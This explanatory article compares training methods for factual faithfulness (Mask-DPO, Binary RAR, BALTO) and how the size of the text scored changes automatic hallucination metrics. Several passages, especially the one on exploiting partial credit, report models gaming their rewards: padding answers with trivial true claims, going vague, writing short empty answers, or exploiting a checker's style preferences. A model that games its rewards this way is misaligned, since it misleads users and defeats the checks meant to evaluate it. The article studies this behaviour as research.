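In many newer training methods, a language model writes several responses to the same request, a checker scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because these methods don't imitate references, they avoid mismatches between references and their sources. But the model's own responses also mix supported and unsupported sentences, so researchers still have to choose between scoring each sentence and scoring the whole response.

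### The credit problem

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x. Each pair has a winner W and a loser L, and the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] − β log [π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable than it was at the start and the loser less probable.

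Suppose a model summarises the article about the Harbour Street library twice. The winner is:

> The library shuts on Monday for roof repairs. The council is paying £40,000. Amos Reed founded the library in 1911.

The loser is:

> The library shuts on Monday. It will reopen in June. Amos Reed's family is paying for the repairs.

The first summary should be preferred because it has one unsupported sentence and the second has two. But DPO will also make the first summary's unsupported sentence about the founder more probable and the second summary's true first sentence less probable.

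The reason is that a model writes its sentences in order, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] = Σᵢ Δ(wᵢ), where Δ(wᵢ) = log [π(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / π₀(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

The loss depends only on the difference between the winner's sum and the loser's, so each training step pushes every sentence in the winner up and every sentence in the loser down with the same weight.

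DPO can still teach a model to favour supported sentences, provided that winners really are more faithful than losers. Suppose the winner has eight supported sentences and two unsupported ones, while the loser has four and six. DPO pushes the probability of the winner's sentences up and the loser's down, so six of the 20 pushes go the wrong way. But supported sentences get eight pushes up and four down, while unsupported ones get two up and six down, so the wrong pushes weaken the training signal without reversing it.

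### Masking sentences in preference pairs

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed the training updates that push the model in the wrong direction. They had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 responses to each training question. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, then labelled each sentence as correct, contradictory, unverifiable or containing no facts. Correct sentences and those containing no facts counted as clean. The response with the highest share of clean sentences became the winner, and the one with the lowest share the loser.

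With u = 0 for a clean sentence and u = 1 for any other, the masked sums are

M(W) = Σ Δ(wᵢ) over sentences with uᵢ = 0

M(L) = Σ Δ(lⱼ) over sentences with uⱼ = 1

and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β M(W) − β M(L) )

In the library pair, the model would learn from the first two sentences of the winner and the last two of the loser. The masked sentences stay in the text as context for the sentences after them.

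Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 new questions from the ANAH dataset. They graded the answers with ANAH-v2 and FActScore, which splits a response into individual facts and reports the share that are correct.

| Training | Clean sentences | Share of sentences that are clean | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 of 937 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO without masking | 447 of 653 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
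| DPO with masking | 548 of 709 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

The sentence counts fit the account of the credit problem. Ordinary DPO raised the score by making answers shorter, and the number of clean sentences fell slightly, as expected if training also discourages true sentences in losing responses. With masking, that number rose by almost a fifth.

Masking added 9.1 points when scored by ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, but only 2.1 when scored by FActScore. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the model learned to score well on ANAH-v2. FActScore counted an average of 5.95 correct facts per answer before training, 5.71 after ordinary DPO and 5.90 after masked DPO, so masking avoided most of the loss seen with ordinary DPO.

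On a separate test of 183 biographies, masked DPO raised FActScore from 30.29% to 39.39%. The model became more accurate largely by writing less. Correct facts per biography fell from 16.83 to 12.16, and incorrect facts fell from 31.57 to 15.24. FactTune, an earlier method that applies DPO to whole responses, scored 37.97% and averaged 15.93 correct facts per biography. Someone who wants a full biography might prefer FactTune's output, despite its lower score.

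Mask-DPO also uses a whole-response score, the share of clean sentences, to decide which response wins. Sentences without facts count as clean, so padding can help a response win, and the mask then leaves the padding in. In the paper's sample answers about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained model's answer ends with a hope that the explanation helps, and the untrained model's does not. One example is weak evidence that training adds padding, but the scoring rule does not discourage it.

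A smaller unit is useful only if its labels are good. Gu and colleagues also tried SePO, which estimates a reward for each token with a model that had not been trained on this task. SePO scored 58.45%, ten points below ordinary DPO.

### One reward for the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, took the opposite approach. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is

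r = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

Each training prompt has up to ten stored web pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages for each response, and a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole response. Because this check doesn't split the response into claims, it is two to four times as fast as a claim-by-claim check.

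The model learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It writes eight responses to a prompt, and each response gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes every token of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of the eight responses pass, those two each have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each have about −0.58. A response with one false sentence out of ten gets the same −0.58 as a response in which all ten are false.

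A strict rule that rewards a response only if the checker finds no false sentences solves half of this seemingly severe credit problem. If the checker is accurate, training never encourages a false sentence. True sentences in failed responses are still wrongly discouraged, but similar sentences in passing responses are encouraged. Under a reward for the share of correct claims, a response with several false sentences can have a positive advantage because the other seven responses are worse.

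The strict rule works poorly when nearly every response fails. If all eight responses to a prompt get a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from that prompt because there are no differences in reward to compare. With ten sentences per response and an independent 20% chance of error in each, about 11% of responses would pass, and about 40% of groups of eight would have no passing response.

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims and checks each one against evidence. This second reward was the share of claims that the evidence supported. The first two columns of the table show the share of claims in long answers that were wrong or unsupported. The next two show the share of wrong answers to short questions when the prompt allowed the model to say it didn't know. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a language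 model compare responses, and higher scores are better.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The largest difference was in helpfulness. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. For long answers, Binary RAR did clearly better than the VeriScore reward on biographies but performed about the same on WildHallucinations, which covers a wider range of subjects. The VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score less on the smaller Qwen3-4B, by about 8%.

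Rewarding whole responses therefore improved a score that counts individual claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Mask-DPO, which uses finer labels, lost more than a quarter of its correct facts on a similar task.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstaining. The response "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

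### How a model can exploit partial credit

Suppose a response makes eight claims and six are supported. A reward equal to the share of supported claims would be 0.75. If the model adds eight obvious truths, the reward rises to 14/16, or 0.875, although both errors remain. In general, adding k supported claims to a response with S supported claims out of T raises the share from S/T to (S + k)/(T + k), unless every claim was already supported. A model can also raise this reward by replacing risky details with vague statements. Neither change raises the binary reward while the response still contains an error.

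Chen and colleagues saw both habits in models trained with the VeriScore reward. They also tried three variations:

- The first gave a reward of 1 whenever VeriScore was above 0.5. Helpfulness still fell.
- The second gave partial credit for the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model wrote accurate but less relevant statements.
- The third asked the Binary RAR checker for a rating from 0 to 10. The model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles.

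They conclude that the reward must be binary and judge the response as a whole. The first variation is weak evidence for judging the whole response, because a response can pass a threshold of 0.5 with almost half its claims unsupported, and padding can help it pass. A fairer test would require every extracted claim to be supported.

Other evidence confirms the incentive but does not always show the behaviour. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined FactGRPO, whose reward adds terms for detail and relevance to a score of S/(1 + T). The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term had little influence. Such claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that produced long answers. However, the model's training run was only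 a tenth of the original length, and a longer one might have taught it to exploit the reward more.

Models can also exploit binary rewards by saying very little. GRPO normally penalizes a model for moving too far from the original model. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty low in one test, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The good AlpacaEval result therefore depends on these safeguards as well as on the reward.

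### "Not contradicted" is weaker than "supported"

Binary RAR's instructions to the checker explicitly allow information that is missing from the documents, as long as it doesn't contradict them. The sentence about Amos Reed would pass, since the article doesn't mention who founded the library. Under ANAH-v2's rules the same sentence would count as unverifiable, and Mask-DPO would treat it as an error.

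The weaker rule is reasonable for questions that a model answers from memory, because a search may fail to find evidence for a true claim, which a stricter checker would then penalize. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If every claim had to be supported, a single false rejection would fail the whole response.

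Binary RAR's "not contradicted" rule could miss most errors in summarisation. About 95% of the hallucinated spans in the doctors' texts that Hegselmann and colleagues studied added something to the source instead of contradicting it. Models may make a different mix of errors from doctors, but anyone who used Binary RAR to train a summariser would probably need to change the rule to "supported". That rule would be harder to satisfy and could increase the number of groups in which every response fails.

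### Comparing the rewards directly

The results for Mask-DPO and Binary RAR can't show which level of scoring is better. The two studies trained different models on different questions. Mask-DPO training used a fixed set of pairs, while Binary RAR training scored new responses throughout. Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with DPO, but only with the unmasked version. Both studies also concern factuality. Their models answered from memory, so saying they didn't know was often the best response, whereas a summariser can look at the source.

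In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison on tasks in which the model receives the source documents. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used the same checker for every reward. The first reward was 1 for a response without hallucinations and 0 otherwise, and the second was the share of correct claims. The third method, BALTO, gives credit to individual tokens.

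BALTO first extracts claims and checks them against the documents. In an unsupported claim, it looks for the smallest part that makes the claim wrong. If a response states that revenue fell by 11.4% and only the figure is wrong, only the tokens of "11.4%" get a penalty. With N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

−1 for each wrong token, N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a supported claim, and 0 for the rest

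In a response with four wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.1. The total credit is zero, so adding supported claims doesn't increase it. A response with no errors gets no credit, which also removes the incentive to pad.

The argument for rewarding parts of a response separately is that errors take up little of the text. In financial answers from Qwen3-8B, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, yet 94.7% of groups of eight responses included at least one response with an error.

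The table gives two percentages for each test. The first is the share of responses with no hallucination, a strict whole-response score. The second measures how much information the response keeps compared with the untrained model's. ConFiQA contains questions with conflicting evidence, RAGTruth covers several document-based tasks, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions. FSPO is an earlier method that adjusts a whole-response reward for individual tokens.

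| Model and reward | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| 8B, binary | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| 8B, share of claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| 8B, FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| 8B, BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 4B, untrained | 80.3 / – | 62.2 / – | 57.1 / – |
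| 4B, binary | 97.8 / 96.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
| 4B, share of claims | 88.0 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| 4B, FSPO | 95.8 / 98.5 | 87.3 / 57.3 | 77.4 / 42.9 |
| 4B, BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

On the 8B model, partial credit beat the binary reward on both measures in all three tests, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. On the 4B model, the binary reward gave more faithful responses in two of the three tests, but its responses on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval kept less than a quarter of the information.

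Two differences in design may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues' checker counts unsupported claims as errors, so saying less is a safer way to earn the binary reward in their setup than in Chen and colleagues'. Li and colleagues' published GRPO objective also has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty led to short, empty answers. If this explanation is right, a binary reward can work if something else keeps the answers from losing content.

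BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six comparisons, leading partial credit by between less than one point and eleven points. But when Li and colleagues multiply the faithfulness and information percentages, the untrained 4B model, whose information score is 100% by definition, beats every trained version on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval (62.2 against BALTO's 53.3, and 57.1 against 37.3). On FinLLM-Eval, a separate judge also preferred the 4B model trained with partial credit to the one trained with BALTO in 57.7% of comparisons.

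Much of BALTO's advantage depends on details other than the size of the unit. On FinLLM-Eval with the 8B model, penalising the whole claim instead of only the wrong tokens cut the share of fully faithful responses from 92.5% to 82.4%. Removing the positive credit for supported tokens cut it to 78.2%, and giving each supported token a fixed credit of 1 cut it to 49.6%. FSPO also works on tokens, but on RAGTruth the 8B model trained with it was much less faithful than with either whole-response reward.

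Labelling mistakes also reduce faithfulness. When Li and colleagues deliberately labelled 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, the faithful share fell to 76.5%. Leaving 20% of the wrong tokens unflagged lowered it only to 87.5%. The first change introduced many more mistakes because supported tokens are far more numerous, but their checker also tends to flag supported text. In a human check of 90 samples, about a fifth of the claims it flagged as hallucinated were not.

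A method can also combine both levels. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) adds a reward for each sentence to rewards for the correctness and format of the whole response, so that every token gets the sum of the two. FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, likewise adds a sentence-level term to a whole-response loss. On their common test, its claims in biographies were supported 34.3% of the time, against 35.1% for the Llama model before training, a difference that could be chance. FLAME, which ranks whole responses by their share of correct claims, didn't improve on the untrained model either (33.8%). Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one small model and with less computation than the original papers used, but their results are still a reason not to compare methods by the gains that their inventors report.

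### Training summarisers with labelled spans

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-grained labels on summaries of news articles and dialogues. Four small models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o marked the spans that were inconsistent with the source. The baseline filtered whole summaries, training each model only on those with no marked spans.

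Their most stable method, unlikelihood training, also learns from the rejected summaries. For a summary with marked spans, the loss is

loss = −ε Σ log(1 − p(token)), summed over the tokens in marked spans

where p is the probability that the model gives the token and ε is the weight on bad examples. The loss falls as the marked tokens become less probable, and the other tokens in the summary have no effect. This goes further than masking, which only stops a model from learning bad tokens.

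Another method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in parameters to the original model and subtracts part of the second's. The paper's version uses the labels only to sort whole summaries into two groups.

The table gives consistency scores on SAMSum, a set of dialogues, as judged by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5.

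| Model | Faithful summaries only | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 4.035 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.170 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 4.528 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.581 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Both methods usually improved on filtering, but the improvement may come from training on bad summaries at all rather than from marking which words were bad. On the two larger models, the method that doesn't use the position of the errors did slightly better. Huang and colleagues did not test DPO or a penalty on every token of an unfaithful summary, either of which would help to separate these explanations. GPT-4o also graded the results after labelling the data. The methods also helped when measured by AlignScore, a separate metric, but BARTScore often gave the opposite result.

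Grading by the sentence rather than by the whole response doesn't necessarily change which training method looks better. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports similar trends among its methods when a checker scored summaries both ways.

### Whole-summary preferences in a clinical study

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) studied the same task as Hegselmann and colleagues, using the Brief Hospital Course to write instructions for patients. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary marked the hallucinations. The table shows the counts for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

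| Method | Not in the source | Contradicts the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' references | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference training on corrected summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the clinicians' own texts nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. Unsupported procedures rose from two to 11 and unsupported medications from one to eight. A capable model that had mostly kept to the source learned from these texts to add facts that the source lacked. The training loss would be expected to have this effect when the references themselves contain such facts.

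For the preference training, a detector marked suspect spans in the model's draft summary, and the model revised the draft. Ordinary DPO, with no mask, then used the revision as the preferred summary and the draft as the rejected one. The method therefore used span labels to make the pairs but trained on preferences between whole summaries.

The credit problem should be milder in such pairs. If the draft and the revision begin with the same sentences, the Δ terms for those sentences are identical in both sums and cancel. After the first change, later sentences follow different text, so even identical ones cancel only approximately. Training then concentrates on what the revision changed, much as it would with a mask. The cancellation is incomplete because the instructions also ask the model to add important information that the draft left out.

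The study doesn't include masked DPO or pairs made without a detector, so it can't show how much the fine labels contributed to the fall from 29 to 15. A comparison without preference training gives some indication. When the model revised its drafts without a detector, 31 hallucinations remained, compared with 25 and 22 with the two detectors. The counts are small, and the paper reports preference training only with the detector that left 25.

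Preference training removed two thirds of the additions but none of the contradictions, which made up eight of the 15 remaining errors. Hegselmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they cleaned references by hand.

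## How automatic metrics change with the size of the text they are given

Most of the hallucination rates used to compare filters, revisers and training rewards come from automatic metrics. A metric's result for a summary can change with the amount of text it processes at a time, so a difference between two methods may partly reflect the metric's setup.

### Three separate choices

Researchers who call a metric "sentence-level" may be describing any of three choices:

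- how much of the source the metric reads at once
- how much of the summary it scores at once
- whether they test its scores against human judgements of sentences, whole summaries or systems

These choices are independent. For example, a program can score each summary sentence against the whole article and average the scores. Researchers can then test that average against human labels for whole summaries.

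The level of the test matters because a metric can do well at one level and badly at another. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe two common calculations. Suppose J systems each summarise the same N documents. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the documents, then compares the metric's J averages with the J human averages. A summary-level correlation compares the scores for one document at a time and averages the results:

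r = (1/N) Σᵢ Corr( (xᵢ₁, …, xᵢⱼ), (zᵢ₁, …, zᵢⱼ) )

where xᵢⱼ is the metric's score for the summary of document i by system J, and zᵢⱼ is the human score. With only two systems, each correlation is +1 if the metric and the human judges prefer the same summary and −1 if they don't. A metric that agrees with people on 60 of 100 documents therefore has a summary-level correlation of 0.2. Its system-level correlation can still be 1, because it only has to put two averages in the right order. Such a metric might be good enough for a leaderboard but too unreliable for choosing which training pairs to drop.

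The form of the human labels can greatly change a score. In an extreme case from Belikova and Rykov, a single prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00. The term "sentence-level" can also refer to a type of error rather than a way of scoring. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use it in *Halluverse-M3* for a statement with no counterpart in the correct text.

### How SummaC exposes an unsupported sentence

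Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models went badly. In one test, an entailment model with no further training classified summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed the poor results on giving whole documents and whole summaries to models that had learned from pairs of single sentences.

The paper illustrates the problem with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An entailment model that reads both texts whole gives a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the summary. SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of sentences:

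| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column is the strongest support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence. The third column has a maximum of only 0.04, so the unsupported sentence is easy to find. The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS, then averages the maxima:

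score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

where n is the number of summary sentences and Eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. The score is 0.67 here, and it would be 0.985 without the third sentence. Taking the minimum instead of the mean would give 0.04.

SummaC therefore locates errors well, but because it averages, its final score is less sensitive to a single error as summaries get longer.

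Taking the maximum of each column has a different weakness. A longer source gives the model more chances to mistake an unsupported summary sentence for a supported one. Suppose each document sentence has an independent 1% chance of wrongly appearing to entail an unsupported summary sentence. The chance that at least one does would be 28% in an article of 33 sentences, the average in one of the paper's test sets, and almost 100% in a hospital record of 900 sentences. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

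Laban and colleagues also built a version, SummaC-Conv, that relies less on the single highest value. It sorts each column's values into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to turn the counts into a score for the sentence. It then averages the sentence scores as before. They trained the layer on 10,000 summaries, some with errors that a program had inserted.

Both versions of SummaC were tested on six collections of news summaries, using one human label for each whole summary. SummaC-ZS reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%. The best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the summary and its source, reached 69.4%.

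### How a better entailment model changed the result

The same paper tested SummaC-ZS with text split into pieces of different sizes and with two entailment models. One model was trained on MNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a newer collection. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Source piece | Summary piece | MNLI only | MNLI and VitaminC |
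|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Full text | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Full text | Sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | Full text | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Full text | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| One sentence | Full text | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| One sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Comparing single sentences instead of full texts raised the older model's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. The better model scored 72.1% either way. Much of the advantage of comparing sentences therefore came from the older model's weakness with long texts, which better training data removed.

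The table also separates the effect of splitting the source from that of splitting the summary. With the better model, scoring one summary sentence at a time improved results by 1.0 to 3.7 points at every size of source piece. Splitting the source did not help, and the best result, 73.1%, came from checking each summary sentence against the full article.

Laban and colleagues nevertheless recommend splitting both the source and the summary into single sentences, partly because of SummaC-Conv. With the better model, it scored 74.4% with single source sentences and 74.7% with blocks of two. SummaC-Conv needs several source pieces to fill its bins, so there was no full-article result. Most of the summaries also had three sentences or fewer, which limits how much splitting them could change the scores.

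### Why source pieces must not be smaller than summary pieces

In the table, accuracy was low wherever the source pieces were smaller than the summary pieces. With the better model, comparing whole summaries with single source sentences gave the worst result of all, 68.4%. One sentence of an article can rarely support everything in a summary, so even a faithful summary gets a low score.

Sentence fusion, in which one summary sentence combines facts from several places, can cause the same problem. An editor could summarise the article about the Harbour Street library as "The council is paying £40,000 for roof repairs that will close the library on Monday". The closure, the day and the roof are in the article's first sentence, and the council and the money are in its second. Neither entails the whole summary sentence, so a program that looks for one supporting sentence may reject the summary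 even though it is faithful. The second sentence also refers to the repairs only as "the work", which a model can't interpret without the first.

Larger source pieces reduce the problem, but a summary sentence can still combine facts from either side of a boundary. SummaC's two-sentence blocks pair sentences 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, so if a summary sentence fuses sentences 2 and 3, no single block supports it. Overlapping blocks would fix this case. If the facts are pages apart, the program has to collect the relevant sentences first, as an alignment procedure does, or read the whole source.

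### Metrics on hospital summaries

The strongest evidence for small pieces comes from hospital text. In their 2023 meta-evaluation, Adams and colleagues compared metrics with clinicians' judgements of 245 sentences from 29 summaries. For each sentence, they calculated the share of medical terms and actions that the clinicians had marked as mistaken, then measured how closely each metric's sentence scores followed that share. The clinicians' judgements therefore always applied to single sentences, while the text given to the metrics varied.

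The study tested seven ways of choosing the evidence for a summary sentence, using up to 42 variants of the metrics. The table gives the correlations between the metrics' scores and the clinicians' judgements.

| Evidence from the source | Average number of sentences | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that each add word overlap | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Sentences that each add similarity in meaning | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
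| Five with most word overlap | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Five closest in meaning | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Best-matching section of a note | 13.2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| All that share a medical concept | 15.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Full source | 921.2 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

The metrics did far worse with the full source, but most of them couldn't take all of it as input. When the notes exceeded a metric's input limit, the program kept the source sentences with the most word overlap until the input was full. The result applies to metrics with short input limits, and a model that can process all the notes might do better. The shortest evidence was the safest choice across metrics but not the best for every one, since the highest correlation, 0.54, came from evidence that averaged 13 sentences.

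Some metrics may also have done well with short evidence because they were measuring copying more than support. A program that picks the source sentence with the most word overlap makes copying easy to detect. The share of words copied from the notes followed the clinicians' judgements about as closely as the average metric did with the shortest evidence.

Adams and colleagues warn that short evidence can make a metric inaccurate when the order of events matters. For example, an outdated laboratory result looks fully supported unless the evidence also includes the later notes.

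They also compared scoring one summary sentence at a time with scoring the whole summary:

| Metric | Evidence | Sentence at a time | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Sentences that each add word overlap | 0.516 | 0.438 |
| BARTScore | Sentences with most word overlap | 0.481 | 0.424 |
| BERTScore | Full source | 0.464 | 0.357 |

BARTScore is the average log probability that a summarisation model assigns to each token of a text, given the source. Scoring a whole summary required more evidence than fits in BART's input, so the study used a Longformer model for whole summaries and BART for single sentences. In one version, the Longformer model received up to 300 source sentences and BART received five. The size of the summary piece, the amount of evidence and the model changed together, so the BARTScore results can't show which of them mattered.

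The BERTScore comparison is cleaner because the model and the source stayed the same. The only difference was whether the model processed each summary sentence alone or with the others, and each sentence got its own score either way. Adams and colleagues suggest that neighbouring sentences added noise because clinical writing jumps from topic to topic. If so, processing sentences alone may help less in text that flows better.

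The sample is also small. The 245 sentences come from only 29 summaries by one model, so they may not be independent. Even if they were, a correlation near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The differences in the table are about 0.06 to 0.11, so they are less certain than the gap between short evidence and the full source.

Results on other long documents are less consistent. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, a program found the most similar source sentences and added some of the text around them. It scored the summary sentence against each of these passages and kept the highest score, then averaged the scores over the summary.

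They then had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by simplifying them or using synonyms. A good metric should give the original and the rewritten summary the same score. The scores from all six metrics changed to some extent, and including more of the surrounding text made them more stable in some of the three fields but not in others. The metrics were also less reliable on statements that resembled many parts of the source, for which a few retrieved passages may not be enough.

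MiniCheck could take up to 32,000 tokens and received the full document. Its scores changed the least overall, though it performed poorly on rewrites that used negation. This is weak evidence that a model built for long inputs doesn't need short passages. But stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, since a metric that gave every summary the same score would also be stable.

### Splitting summaries for newer checkers

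A small classifier can still miss an error when it gives a whole text a single score. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) tested HHEM, the detection model behind Vectara's leaderboard, on summaries from the HaluEval benchmark. When HHEM gave each summary one score, it caught 32.2% of the summaries with hallucinations. It caught 54.4% when they divided the summaries into segments, retrieved the matching parts of the source, and failed any summary with a low-scoring segment.

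The segmented version passed fewer of the faithful summaries (69.0%, down from 79.4%), though overall accuracy rose from 55.8% to 61.7%. It also used a language model to prepare the evidence, so the improvement may come partly from better evidence. This preparation added about eight hours to a ten-minute job, and it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.7% on short answers to questions, where there was little to split.

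*LongNovel* (2026) applies a similar method with large language models as judges. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English books, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The passages are about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In the basic setting, a judge reads the passage and the whole summary and gives a consistency score from 0 to 5. A score of 2 or below counts as a hallucination.

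In the segmented setting, a program cuts the summary into pieces of about 75 characters without breaking sentences. The judge compares each piece with a matching window of the source. If the piece scores 2 or below, the judge rechecks it against the whole source, and a second low score fails the entire summary. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | 64,000 tokens: whole summary | 64,000 tokens: segments | 100,000 tokens: whole summary | 100,000 tokens: segments |
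|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.680 | 0.510 | 0.670 | 0.500 |

Segmenting made almost no difference to GPT-5.2-chat. There were 100 summaries at each length, so the gains are equivalent to two more correct verdicts at 64,000 tokens and one more at 100,000. But it reduced DeepSeek-v3 to guessing. (The paper's text gives 0.530 for DeepSeek-v3 at 64,000 tokens, but its table gives 0.510.)

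The paper attributes the difference to the number of decisions the judge makes. If a 1,200-word summary has 60 sentences, a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of supported sentences, with independent errors, would fail 45% of fully faithful summaries. A more accurate judge can make more decisions before its mistakes outweigh the benefit of judging smaller segments. The results for other segment sizes fit this explanation. DeepSeek-v3 improved as the segments grew from 50 to 150 characters, while GPT-5.2-chat did best at 75 characters for the shorter passages and 100 for the longer ones.

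This experiment mainly tests small summary pieces, because the source windows remained large. The judge read an average of 36,000 to 38,000 tokens per call for the 64,000-token passages and about 59,000 for the 100,000-token ones. For a 64,000-token passage, sixty such calls would take roughly 35 times as much reading as one call with the whole passage, which is a lot of extra reading for two more correct verdicts in 100.

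Whole-summary judging may be becoming more reliable on long texts. DeepSeek-v4-flash, another model in the study, scored 0.785 on the shortest passages and 0.830 on the longest, with no segmenting. The passages differ between lengths, so these figures don't mean that longer texts are easier, but the model showed no sign of the decline seen in many others. MiniCheck-7B scored 0.500 on the shortest passages, the same as guessing, and lower on the longer ones. As in an earlier comparison of entailment models, weaker models seem to need more help from splitting. However, splitting can also lower a weak judge's score when any failed piece fails the whole summary.

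### Finding an error and finding all of them

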